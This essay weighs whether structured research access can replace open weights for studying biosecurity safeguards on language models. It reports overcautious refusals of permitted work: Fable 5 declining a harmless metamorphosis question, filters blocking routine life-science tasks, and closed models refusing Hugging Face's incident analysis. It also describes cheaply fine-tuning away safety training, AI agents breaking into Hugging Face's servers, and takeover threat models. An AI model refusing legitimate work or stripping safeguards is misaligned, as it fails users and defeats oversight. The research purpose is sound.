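# Structured research access as a substitute for open weights in biosecurity safeguard research

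## Misuse safeguards and the kinds of access needed to study them

Language models trained on scientific text learn some biology that could help someone make a weapon. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are measures meant to keep a model from giving harmful help. Much of the research on whether these safeguards hold, and on how people might undo them, uses open-weight models. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) defines these as models whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the learned numbers that determine a model's output. Anyone who downloads them can also remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

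Under structured access, the developer keeps the weights and lets researchers use the model within technical and administrative rules. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, take the idea from Toby Shevlane, who says the rules should prevent harmful use and stop users from escaping them by modifying or reproducing the model. The restriction on modifying causes much of the difficulty in biosecurity work, because researchers have to modify the model to test whether a safeguard survives modification.

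### Weights, activations, gradients and fine-tuning

The software that runs a language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns them into lists of numbers. A stack of layers transforms these lists into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The software converts the scores to probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

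The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers in that calculation that stay the same for every prompt. For practical purposes, a file of weights is the model. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the layers produce for a particular text, so they change with the prompt.

Training sets the weights. The developer chooses a loss function, a formula whose value is high when the output is bad by some standard, and computes its gradient, which shows how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. A training step then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, from w to w − η·∂L/∂w, where w is the weight, L is the loss and η is a small step size. Pretraining repeats this over trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning repeats it on the pretrained model with far fewer examples. Fine-tuning can change behaviour a great deal with little computation, because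 the model already has most of its knowledge and the extra training only has to change how much of that knowledge appears in its output.

### Where each safeguard sits

The earliest safeguard is data filtering, in which the developer removes hazardous documents before pretraining so that the model never learns from them. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue for acting this early because models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and developers find it hard to remove afterwards. The results they review are mixed. Filters that cover a whole scientific domain have markedly reduced what models know about biological risk. One such filter used less than 1% of the model's training compute, though it also removed many harmless documents. Another team found filtering ineffective on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight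 model.

After pretraining, the developer can train the model to decline harmful requests. This refusal training leaves the underlying knowledge in the weights and changes only what the model does with it. A helpful-only model is a version that never had this training. Unlearning goes further by trying to remove a chosen body of knowledge from the finished model. So far the removal has often been shallow. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed it.

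Classifiers are separate systems, usually smaller than the model, that screen prompts or answers and block those they flag as harmful. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a current example. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the company's widely available top-tier model, the request falls back to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It later rewrote the rules behind the classifier and retrained it, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. Classifiers are not always fully separate from the model. OpenAI's September 2026 account of preparing GPT-6 Astra for release mentions classifiers that read the model's activations to detect cyber abuse.

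Data filtering, refusal training and unlearning all shape a model's weights, so researchers can study these safeguards in a downloaded model. A downloaded model is poorly suited to studying the classifiers that commercial providers rely on, because classifiers are separate from the weights and anyone who has the weights can run the model without them.

### Measuring, explaining and building

Some experiments measure a safeguard, such as how often a model refuses, how many harmful answers get through, or how much data and compute it takes to undo the protection. Others try to explain the safeguard by finding what happens inside the model when it refuses and whether it still contains the hazardous knowledge. Researchers may also want to build a new safeguard, such as a better unlearning method, which requires changing how the model learns and then measuring the result.

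These purposes roughly match the research areas that Bucknall and Trager use. Evaluation and much robustness work involve measuring safeguards, interpretability research involves explaining them, and alignment research mostly involves building them. Measuring tends to need the least access, but the access needed depends as much on the safeguard as on the purpose. A researcher can count refusals just by sending prompts. Measuring tamper resistance, meaning the data, compute and skill needed to undo a safeguard by changing the model, requires fine-tuning the model or altering its internals, so the researcher needs very different permissions from the provider.

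### A taxonomy of access

Bucknall and Trager sort the ways a researcher can interact with a model into five categories.

- *Sampling* means sending prompts and receiving output automatically. It can extend to seeing the probabilities of the output tokens and choosing the algorithm that picks them.
- *Fine-tuning* covers ordinary supervised training on examples, training with a loss function that the researcher supplies, and reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from a reward signal.
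- *Inspecting* means viewing the weights, activations, gradients and other internal values. It includes attaching probes, small classifiers that learn to predict some property from the activations.
- *Modifying* means changing those values while the model runs. In an ablation, for instance, the researcher sets part of the model to zero or to its average value and watches what happens to the output.
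- *Meta* access is their label for information and related materials: training data, snapshots from different stages of training, details of the architecture, and "model families", sets of models that differ in one known respect.

Researchers can inspect and modify a model without seeing its raw weights or activations. For example, they can train a probe on activations or ablate a component this way. A provider could therefore run such experiments on its own machines and return only the results.

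Most policy writing uses a coarser scale, which *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) borrows from software testing. Black-box access shows only inputs and outputs, grey-box access shows some of the internals, and white-box access gives full use of the system, including its weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) assigns specific methods to each level and later groups them into graded access levels for evaluators. The table combines these assignments with Bucknall and Trager's categories, and its row on weights follows the definition in Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024).

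| Form of access | Example in safeguard research | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling: prompts and answers | Count refusals | Black-box |
| Meta: a helpful-only version of the model | Check whether the knowledge is present | Black-box |
| Sampling: token probabilities | See how close the model came to answering | Grey-box |
| Fine-tuning on the researcher's own data | Test whether a refusal survives more training | Grey-box |
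| Inspecting: a limited view of activations | Look for signs of hazardous knowledge during a refusal | Grey-box |
| Fine-tuning with the researcher's own loss function | Try out a new unlearning method | White-box |
| Inspecting gradients, modifying activations | Trace which components produce the refusal | White-box |
| Inspecting and modifying weights | Edit the model directly | White-box |

This scale does not cover access to training data and documentation, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access and Charnock and colleagues treat as a separate dimension.

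In 2024 Casper and colleagues classed all fine-tuning as beyond grey-box access, but Charnock and colleagues later classed fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box and only fine-tuning with custom loss functions as white-box. The later classification suits safeguard research better because commercial fine-tuning services already let customers train on their own examples, while the provider usually sets the loss function.

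The labels black-box, grey-box and white-box describe how much access a researcher has to a model's internals, but they are a poor guide to how dangerous that access is. A helpful-only model counts as black-box, yet it will answer requests that the public version declines, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator could misuse one. Token probabilities require grey-box access, one level deeper, but would be of little help to an attacker with no skill in biology.

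Of the forms of access described in the 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues, the most useful for replacing public weights is an intermediate one they call "de facto white-box" access. Researchers can run arbitrary processes on the model indirectly but cannot copy its parameters. In the paper's comparison of techniques, this arrangement supports every attack, interpretability method and form of fine-tuning that full white-box access supports. The comparison shows only what is technically possible, and a provider would still have to build such a service and let outsiders use it freely.

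### One declined question, at each level

In early July 2026, users complained that Fable 5 would not explain how a caterpillar turns into a butterfly, according to NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026). The question is harmless, and here it can stand in for one that a safeguard should block.

A researcher who sees only a model's refusal knows that the deployed system declined that wording of the question. By repeating and rephrasing the question, the researcher can estimate a refusal rate and find words that seem to trigger refusals, but this does not establish the cause. A classifier may have blocked the prompt, the model may have refused because of its refusal training, or the provider may have placed an instruction ahead of the conversation. If the question is harder, the model might decline because it does not know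 the answer, whether because of data filtering, unlearning or lack of ability. Providers sometimes give a hint, as when a Fable 5 user who asked about mitochondria received a notice that the safeguards had flagged the message.

To find out why a deployed system does not answer a question, a researcher needs to be able to turn off the classifier and to query a helpful-only twin, a version of the model without refusal training. Suppose the system does not answer a question about metamorphosis. If the ordinary model answers once the provider turns the classifier off, the classifier was responsible. If the ordinary model still declines but the helpful-only twin answers well, the model has the knowledge and refusal training is the likely cause. If the twin also fails, either the model lacks the knowledge or the researcher has not found the right way to ask. Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5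 share one underlying model, with some safeguards lifted for Mythos 5. Comparing them is close to turning the classifier off, but Mythos 5 is not a helpful-only model and may still refuse some questions.

Studying the twin shows that knowledge exists somewhere in a closely related set of weights, but it reveals little about how the deployed model comes to refuse.

Access to **activations** lets a researcher examine the model's internal state during a refusal. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026) examines whether a refusal is "internally stable" or only a surface behavior that leaves hazardous knowledge intact. It uses sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations down into separate features that people can then try to interpret. The full analysis covers two small models from Google's open-weight Gemma family. Applied to the caterpillar question, the same approach might show that features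 related to metamorphosis are active when the model declines, which the text of the refusal would not reveal. That would still be only a correlation. To show that a feature affects the refusal, the researcher has to change it and see whether the output changes, which requires permission to modify activations as well as read them. If an input classifier blocks the prompt first, the model never runs and there are no activations to study.

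In fine-tuning, the researcher trains the model a little further and repeats the question. If the refusal disappears after a handful of unrelated examples, the safeguard was shallow and the model already had the knowledge. If good answers return only after about as much training as it would take to teach the subject from scratch, the knowledge was probably absent. Results between these two are hard to interpret, because training examples that contain biology may themselves teach the knowledge being tested for. Careful researchers therefore compare the model with one that never had the knowledge. The provider of a hosted model may also screen the training data, which is why Charnock and colleagues specify "unfiltered" fine-tuning.

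With a copy of the weights, the researcher can do all of this without asking the provider, and can also write new training procedures, edit individual parameters and rerun the experiment on an identical model years later. However, the weights do not include the provider's classifier, so the refusal that started the inquiry may not occur on the downloaded copy. They also do not reveal the training data, which would settle whether the model saw the relevant texts.

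### When "the model" is a classifier

The caterpillar case is one example of a common problem in published refusal figures. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 61 routine tasks from published life-science research and 46 fictional tasks with a concealed hazard. They tested 16 combinations of model and agent software, and recorded refusals by the provider's filter separately from refusals by the model itself. In most combinations, the filter accounted for most of the refusals. With GPT-5.5, the clearest example, the filter blocked 40% of attempts at routine tasks and the model declined another 4%.

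GPT-5.5 itself declined only about one in fifteen of the attempts that got past the filter, so the combined 44% alone would give the misleading impression that the model is very cautious. The one-in-fifteen figure does not measure its general tendency to refuse either, because the filter had already removed the most alarming-looking prompts, and nobody knows how the model would have responded to them. The two layers also respond to different things. When the agents had to judge whether a task was acceptable instead of doing it, GPT-5.5's own refusals rose to 20% of routine tasks, while the filter's share stayed at 40%.

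It is hard to tell from outside whether a filter blocked a response or the model itself refused. For Anthropic's models, Wintermute and colleagues counted a response as a filter block whenever it carried the stop reason "refusal". According to an Anthropic developer guide on Fable 5, however, both classifier blocks and the model's own refusals carry that stop reason, and a separate field identifies the classifier. If the same holds for the older Opus and Sonnet models in the benchmark, the study counted too many filter blocks for those models. The GPT-5.5 figures are based on a different signal and do not have this problem.

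Other evaluations do not separate a model's own refusals from blocks by its provider. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives Beam's results on BioTIER, a benchmark from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The scoring counts provider blocks and empty replies as refusals, with no further review. Beam refused 62.9% of the prompts on catastrophic biological harm and ranked second among the models compared. This scoring is a fair measure of what a user would receive. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) similarly defends black-box testing because its results reflect how the deployed system behaves. However, such a ranking compares whole systems, so it cannot show which developer's refusal training works better.

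An answer can mislead researchers in the same way as a refusal. *Refusals and fallback*, in Anthropic's developer documentation, explains that once a conversation has fallen back to another model, later turns can go straight to that model for about an hour without running the requested one. A researcher who asks follow-up questions may then be studying Opus while believing it is Fable. The response records which model produced it, so researchers can avoid this mistake by checking. According to an Anthropic help page, the classifiers review everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so material outside the prompt can also trigger them.

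Providers also change these outer layers without changing the model's name. *BioTIER* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on prompts it should refuse rose from 45.5% to 73.5% when Google changed its safeguards after release. Two teams could run the same prompts on "Gemini 3.1 Pro", one before the change and one after, and reach opposite conclusions about whether it refuses most hazardous requests.

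## The case that controlled access can replace public weights

Google could change the safeguards on Gemini 3.1 Pro after release because it kept the model on its own servers. The ability to make such changes is the main reason to host a model, though it also makes the model awkward to study. Supporters of structured access think researchers could do much of their present work without downloading the model, and the developer could still intervene if a danger was discovered.

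### Lending the tool and keeping the file

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes structured access as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user, with two kinds of control. Use controls are meant to prevent both intended and unintended harm. Some are built into the model, and others are procedures such as vetting users, setting quotas and cutting off people who break the rules. Controls on modification and reproduction protect the use controls, which a user with a copy of the weights could train away.

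Shevlane proposes letting people use a model within set limits without giving them a copy of its weights. He doubts that developers can control a dual-use technology by choosing which information to publish, because users end up knowing either too little to use it at all or enough to use it for anything. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose replies were often offensive. Microsoft published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, but users who found a substitute online could run the full chatbot.

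He compares the arrangement with DNA synthesis. Some laboratories print DNA sequences to order, and they have to screen the orders because a customer could in theory want a sequence for a weapon. Legitimate customers still get their DNA without owning the machine that prints it.

Shevlane accepts that researchers gain from open release, since they can inspect a model and build on it. He predicts that better interfaces would let hosted models "recoup some of the advantages of open source software", including modifiability and interpretability. A developer could vet a researcher's proposed change and then allow it without giving the researcher direct access to the model. For interpretability, the researcher could upload an analysis tool, and the developer would run it on the model and send back the results. Approved researchers might also get deeper access if they agreed not to share anything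 that would help someone rebuild the model.

In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a summary of the same work, Shevlane compares this to research on health records, in which scientists submit code and receive results while the data stay private. He adds that developers could give researchers special logins and snapshots of models from earlier stages of training. The forecast covers only some of the advantages of open source, and Shevlane leaves open how much of a model's inner workings a developer can expose before an attacker could steal the model.

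### Who gets access, and who decides

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, go through the benefits of open release and ask how else a developer could provide them. They think open-sourcing has done more good than harm so far. But they worry that some highly capable models they expected in the near future might pose risks, including help with biological weapons, that outweigh the benefits. They would keep those models' weights private "at least initially".

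Open software benefits from having many people look for faults. Seger and colleagues expect less from this in AI, because flaws in a model are hard to locate and nobody can make users install a safer version, which malicious users have every reason to avoid. A software patch, by contrast, usually fixes the whole fault and spreads through automatic updates. Seger and colleagues suggest inviting outside testers through an interface instead, but the early evidence they give is thin. An OpenAI trial that rewarded the public for reporting safety problems in ChatGPT drew more than 1,500 submissions, which seemed to contain few discoveries beyond those of the company's own testers. The participants had only the ordinary interface, so the trial cannot show what they would have found with deeper access.

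The proposal is to give safety researchers the level of access their work requires. Much benchmarking requires only prompts and answers, while interpretability requires full or nearly full access to the model. Developers would give safety groups privileged access, possibly through a dedicated research interface. Researchers who need the weights could receive them by gated download after the developer checks who they are and what they intend to do. The developer would also keep a record of recipients and, where possible, put a unique fingerprint on each copy.

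The case for controlled access is easier to defend if developers can share weights with selected researchers, because a remote service then doesn't have to support every experiment. But developers who share weights lose some of the control that motivated the proposal. A leaked copy is as hard to recall as a published one, and Shevlane points out that a developer cannot monitor what users do with software on their own machines.

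Somebody has to choose which researchers get access. Seger and colleagues expect that developers with too many requests would favour people they know, or those whose work suits their commercial interests. They propose that a body representing several stakeholder groups mediate access, and suggest that the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce, then new, might do this. The body could also decide what level of access each researcher gets. Otherwise the field may end up with "independence by permissions", in which academics do sound, independent work but only on questions the developer permits. Shevlane proposes a central repository, a "GitHub for structured access", which would host models from many developers and standardise decisions about who may do what. Academic laboratories that build models but cannot afford their own hosting could also use it.

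Such a body is also part of Shevlane's answer to the charge that structured access concentrates power in a few companies. He argues that publishing the weights lets each user do as they like with the model but gives nobody a say in what others do with it. This argument is strong in biosecurity, because the people harmed by one user's weapon would have had no say in the decision to release the model.

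### White-box methods without a copy

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper and colleagues argue that outsiders need to do much more than send prompts, and that a developer can provide the access this requires without releasing the model. If outsiders only need to send prompts, an ordinary commercial interface is enough and the debate over weights hardly matters.

A model accepts far too many possible prompts for anyone to try them all, so queries can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out. Casper and colleagues think that examining the model's internals can provide evidence that a failure is absent. Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user's opinions. If a user mentions being conservative or liberal, and a classifier trained on the model's internal representations cannot tell which, that is better evidence that the model will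 not adjust its answers to the user's politics than any number of balanced replies. The same reasoning applies to unlearning. Finding no trace of a hazardous subject in the activations is stronger evidence that the model has lost the knowledge than a series of wrong answers, although the investigators may have used a weak method. Casper and colleagues admit that the tools are imperfect.

Casper and colleagues also report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from prompts that researchers had developed using an open-source model's gradients and then tried on the closed models. They take this as a sign that many black-box methods are indirect versions of white-box ones. Public weights were therefore helping researchers test closed models, and a substitute would have to let researchers compute gradients on the closed models themselves.

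The main technical route is the "de facto white-box" access described earlier, offered through an interface. Auditors could also work on the developer's premises, under confidentiality rules like those in financial auditing. In one design, auditors get complete access to mock versions of the model and its data, develop their experiment there, and then submit it to run on the real system. This could suit safeguard research, because a new training method usually fails several times before it works, and most of those failures could happen on the mock-up.

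Withholding the weights does not by itself make such an interface safe. Casper and colleagues note that a small subset of the weights might be harmless to share, but certain combinations of weights and activations could let someone reconstruct the parameters. They want a procedure that lets a developer object to a request and have someone adjudicate the dispute. They also describe designing a comprehensive, flexible and secure interface as an open area of research.

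Their paper is about auditors, a limited group with a mandate to examine a particular system. Public weights also serve students and small laboratories that try out ideas nobody has commissioned. Auditors may be able to work without a copy of the weights, but that does not show that the whole research field can.

### The argument as premises

Put together, these works support an argument with four premises:

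1. Nobody can reverse a public release of weights.
2. Safeguard research requires particular operations on a model, such as fine-tuning it or reading its activations. It does not require possession of the weights.
3. A provider can offer those operations remotely without letting users copy the model.
4. The safeguards that matter most are those on closed frontier models, so research on the public weights of other models misses the target.

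The conclusion is that structured access can replace public weights in safeguard research, with less risk and a better choice of models to study.

Hardly anyone disputes the empirical claim that releasing weights is irreversible. It is more pressing because safeguards can be removed cheaply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a team that undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model with public weights, for under $200 of computing. It also cites researchers who removed the protections of a closed model through its fine-tuning service. Hosted models are therefore vulnerable too, but their providers can close the service. How much irreversibility matters depends on what the model can do. The US telecommunications agency NTIA concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. Developers may never regret publicly releasing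 a small research model with little biological knowledge.

Whether researchers need their own copy of a model, or only the ability to perform certain operations on it, is partly a matter of definition and partly an empirical question. Bucknall and Trager's categories make it plausible that the operations are enough, because they break research down into things a person does to a model. One can test this by checking whether actual experiments would work without a copy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) disputes this because some interpretability and alignment research needs direct access to parameters, which interfaces alone do not provide. That is true of ordinary commercial interfaces, but supporters of structured access are proposing interfaces with much deeper access, so the objection counts against them only if nobody can build such interfaces.

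The claim that a provider can offer the operations remotely is entirely empirical and the least settled of the four. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Royal United Services Institute report produced with Google's support, describes the security risks of outside access as "poorly mapped and inadequately standardised". According to the report, developers restrict access because of these risks, which leaves evaluators without the information they need. Since the early proposals, two remote services, one American and one European, have opened the internal states of open-weight models to researchers, according to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026). Hurel and colleagues also report that the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025.

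For closed models, practice lags well behind the proposals. Charnock and colleagues found in January 2026 that external evaluators often still had only black-box access. The AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, prefer evaluation on the developer's premises but call it currently unfeasible. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that neither current nor proposed practices adequately protect the privacy of both developers and evaluators, and that evaluators' privacy has received particularly little attention.

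Charnock and colleagues nevertheless believe that technical safeguards and practices from other industries can probably address the security risks. They may be right, since most of these shortcomings seem to reflect a lack of investment and willingness, and none proves that the service is impossible. But the premise then describes a service that providers could build. A researcher who gave up public weights today would in many cases only be able to send prompts and read the answers.

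The premise about closed frontier models combines a measurable claim about capability with a judgement about which harms matter most. Shevlane argues for studying the strongest models because academics no longer have the computing resources to build them and no company can find every safety problem in its own models without outside help. Seger and colleagues add that some abilities do not reliably appear in smaller models, and that outside researchers sometimes lack the hardware to run large ones even when they have the weights. A hosted service would provide both the model and the hardware.

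The capability gap between open-weight and closed models is small, however. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) put the historical lag of open-weight models at six months or more, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts it at "only several months". The gap may be smaller still in biology. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes an August 2025 OpenAI test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in which the open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model. Leading Chinese open-weight models did about as well. This is a single test, and both kinds of model have advanced since. If the result holds more widely, though, the safeguards on open-weight models matter in their own right, and researchers who download those models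 are studying the right systems.

The case for concentrating on closed models is stronger when the attacker uses both open and closed ones. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* assumes someone who has a weaker open-weight model without guardrails and a stronger proprietary model with them. This person can already use all of the open model's abilities, so the closed model's safeguards protect only the abilities that the open one lacks. When those safeguards are classifiers, public weights don't help researchers study them. The case is weaker for refusal training and unlearning, which change the model's weights. Results from a downloaded model may carry over to a closed one, but researchers can find out only by repeating the experiment on both.

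## The case that public weights are needed, and the conditional views

Defenders of public weights point out that researchers can repeat an experiment on an open and a closed model only if somebody gives them access to the closed one. They also argue that open-weight models already exist and people modify them, so somebody has to find out whether their safeguards survive. This second argument would hold even if every company granted deep access to its models.

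### Testing what users will do to an open model

In their 2026 paper on open-weight models, Casper and colleagues say that public weights widen research and testing. Their example is DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose release allowed independent safety research on a system close to the frontier. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk about the same work, Casper says the value of such research is hard to overstate.

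Casper and colleagues want a balance of open and closed models, rather than the release of every model. They think releasing some models' weights might enable serious misuse, while keeping others closed might hold back science or concentrate power. Many of the same people have worked on both sides of this debate. Elizabeth Seger, who led the 2023 paper on alternatives to open-sourcing, is a co-author of their paper, and Casper also led the 2024 paper on white-box audits.

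Casper and colleagues make their firmest claim about tampering evaluations, which measure what a model will do after someone has altered it. They call these tests necessary for open-weight models because users can alter such models in many ways. Users can fine-tune a model, prune it (delete parts of it), quantize it (store its weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware) or merge it with another model. Any of these changes can weaken safeguards, sometimes when the user means no harm. Most research has covered only fine-tuning, and a defence that withstands one kind of change can fail against another. An ordinary fine-tuning service therefore allows only some of the tests that open models need.

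Defences also tend to do worse when other teams test them than when their inventors do. According to Casper and colleagues, papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other teams attacked such defences, the best held for only several hundred training steps. One step can use several examples, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the pattern is a good reason not to rely on the inventors' own tests.

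Developers publish little about how well their open-weight models resist tampering. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025, each from a different developer, and found tampering evaluations only for OpenAI's gpt-oss. The other developers may have run tests without reporting them. With public weights, outsiders can at least run their own. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* compared Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with and without their safeguards, at sizes from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, measuring refusals and biochemical and cyber capabilities. It found that dangerous capability grew substantially when the safeguards were removed, and that the gap was wider in larger models. To repeat this work through structured access, a team would need Meta and Alibaba to host every size and permit the same changes to each.

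However, part of this argument supports deep access rather than public weights. Tampering evaluations can affect the release decision only if the developer runs them before release, when the weights are still private. Casper says the red team, the people who attack a model to test it, must have the parameters, but a developer can share those with a few testers under contract. Casper and colleagues also describe fine-tuning services as a possible stage on the way to open release. A developer using one this way would usually leave the training data unrestricted, in order to see what users might later do with the weights.

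The main advantage of public weights over structured access is that anyone can test a model again after release, using methods that the developer's chosen testers did not try. But Casper and colleagues note that some major open-weight developers do not consistently protect good-faith safety testers from legal action, and that some impose legal or technical obstacles to testing their safeguards.

### The July 2026 dispute over open weights

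Open weights became a political dispute in the summer of 2026. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, performed nearly as well as leading American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories. Twenty-five companies signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against such restrictions, on 24 July. The number soon passed 70, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) put it at 235 by 2 August.

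The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but reply that closed models are not safe by default either. Attackers can breach or misuse closed models, and the models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. If a few companies hold all the advanced models, each company becomes a single point of failure. The signatories argue that open models let many teams look for weaknesses and develop safeguards, and give defenders capabilities comparable to those of attackers.

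The companies use cyberattacks as their example and do not mention biology. They also do not consider whether researchers could get what they need through deeper access to closed models. Their argument is therefore against relying on closed models as companies now offer them, and it mostly does not apply to the proposals for structured access.

Many signatories would also gain commercially. The State of AI, a commentary site, points out that Nvidia sells more chips if thousands of companies run their own models than if five providers serve everyone. Microsoft hosts open models on its cloud alongside closed ones. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Google and OpenAI, which do sell such access, signed over the following weekend, so commercial interest is an imperfect predictor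 of who signed. The list also includes groups that depend on open weights for research, such as EleutherAI and the interpretability company Goodfire.

AI agents had just attacked one signatory, Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models, breaking into its servers between 9 and 13 July. To reconstruct the attack, the company used other AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it first sent the log to leading closed models through their commercial interfaces. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that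 work".

Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face advises defenders to have such a model ready before an incident. It adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

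The episode is strong evidence that ordinary hosted access can fail legitimate users at a bad moment. It is weaker evidence that they need public weights, because a closed model with fewer restrictions might also have done the analysis. OpenAI did bring Hugging Face into its trusted access programme, which gives approved users more of a model's cyber capabilities, but announced this only on 21 July, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. The attack had ended eight days earlier. The attacking agents also turned out to be OpenAI's own, and it is awkward for an investigator to need permission to use a model from the company whose systems caused the incident.

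Biosecurity researchers face a similar difficulty, since they have to send a model prompts that look dangerous. But Hugging Face wanted a model to read a log, so it could use GLM-5.2 instead of the closed models. Researchers who want to learn how Fable's safeguards work cannot do so by studying GLM-5.2.

Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop misuse, because the people who misuse models are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. But he said open-weight models potentially carry more risk than closed ones, because developers lose control of them after release. He wants mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable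 model, open or closed, tighter chip controls, and action against companies that train their models on the outputs of other companies' models on an industrial scale.

Amodei agreed with much of the letter, including its claims about competition and customers' control. He rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite "at least as likely". His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He wanted tests before release to settle such questions, and mentioned modular training research by Anthropic and AE Studio as a possible way to make open-weight models safer.

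Anthropic has a commercial interest too. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes it as the only frontier laboratory defending a business model that Google and OpenAI also still depend on. Amodei has nevertheless answered, for biology, an argument that the signatories made only about cyberattacks. Defenders can use a capable model to find and repair a flaw in software, but they cannot update a population's immunity the same way. His case is weaker on research, because testing before release can show how dangerous a model is but does not give outside researchers the means to develop better safeguards. None of his three measures would give them access to closed models.

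### Greenblatt's cost-benefit argument

Neither side in that exchange put a number on the harm. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates that releasing the weights of models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. The estimate is relative to a world in which models this capable exist only behind good safeguards. Most of the expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic that kills millions.

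Greenblatt models such a pandemic on COVID-19, which by his figure killed around 30 million people. He thinks open release would raise the yearly chance of one by "somewhat more than 0.1%". A rise of exactly 0.1 percentage points gives 0.001 × 30 million = 30,000 expected deaths. To reach 100,000, the rise must be nearer 0.3 points, or some of the pandemics must be much worse than COVID-19. Greenblatt does stress that the worst cases account for much of the risk. He calls the estimate quite uncertain, chiefly because nobody knows how many moderately competent people would attempt an attack.

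Greenblatt would consider release a mistake if the deaths from biological weapons were its only large effect. He values the damage at between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year and doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large. But he worries most about loss of control, in which very powerful AI systems take over and possibly kill most people. He puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 30%, and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average across the possible outcomes. Open-weight models could lower this risk by helping safety researchers outside the companies and by making the public more aware of what AI can do. He thinks this benefit probably outweighs the deaths from biological weapons.

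He does not say how large the reduction would be, but his other figures imply that a very small one would be enough. Twenty per cent of eight billion people is 1.6 billion, and 100,000 is about 0.006% of that. A year of open release would therefore break even, in lives, if it cut the expected toll by that percentage. This makes his conclusion less surprising than it first looks, but also nearly impossible to check, since nobody can measure so small an effect. Open release might even increase the toll because, as Greenblatt acknowledges, open models also help outsiders build more capable AI.

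He would not campaign for the release of such models, which he describes as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain. He also thinks people who worry most about loss of control should not campaign against their release.

The conclusion depends heavily on what researchers could use instead. Greenblatt names the things that open weights give them: arbitrary fine-tuning, helpful-only models, and access to weights and activations. These are largely what supporters of structured access want companies to provide. If companies gave safety researchers better access, he writes, the benefits of open weights would be "substantially lower". One can write the condition under which release saves lives overall as

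R(1 − s) + A > D

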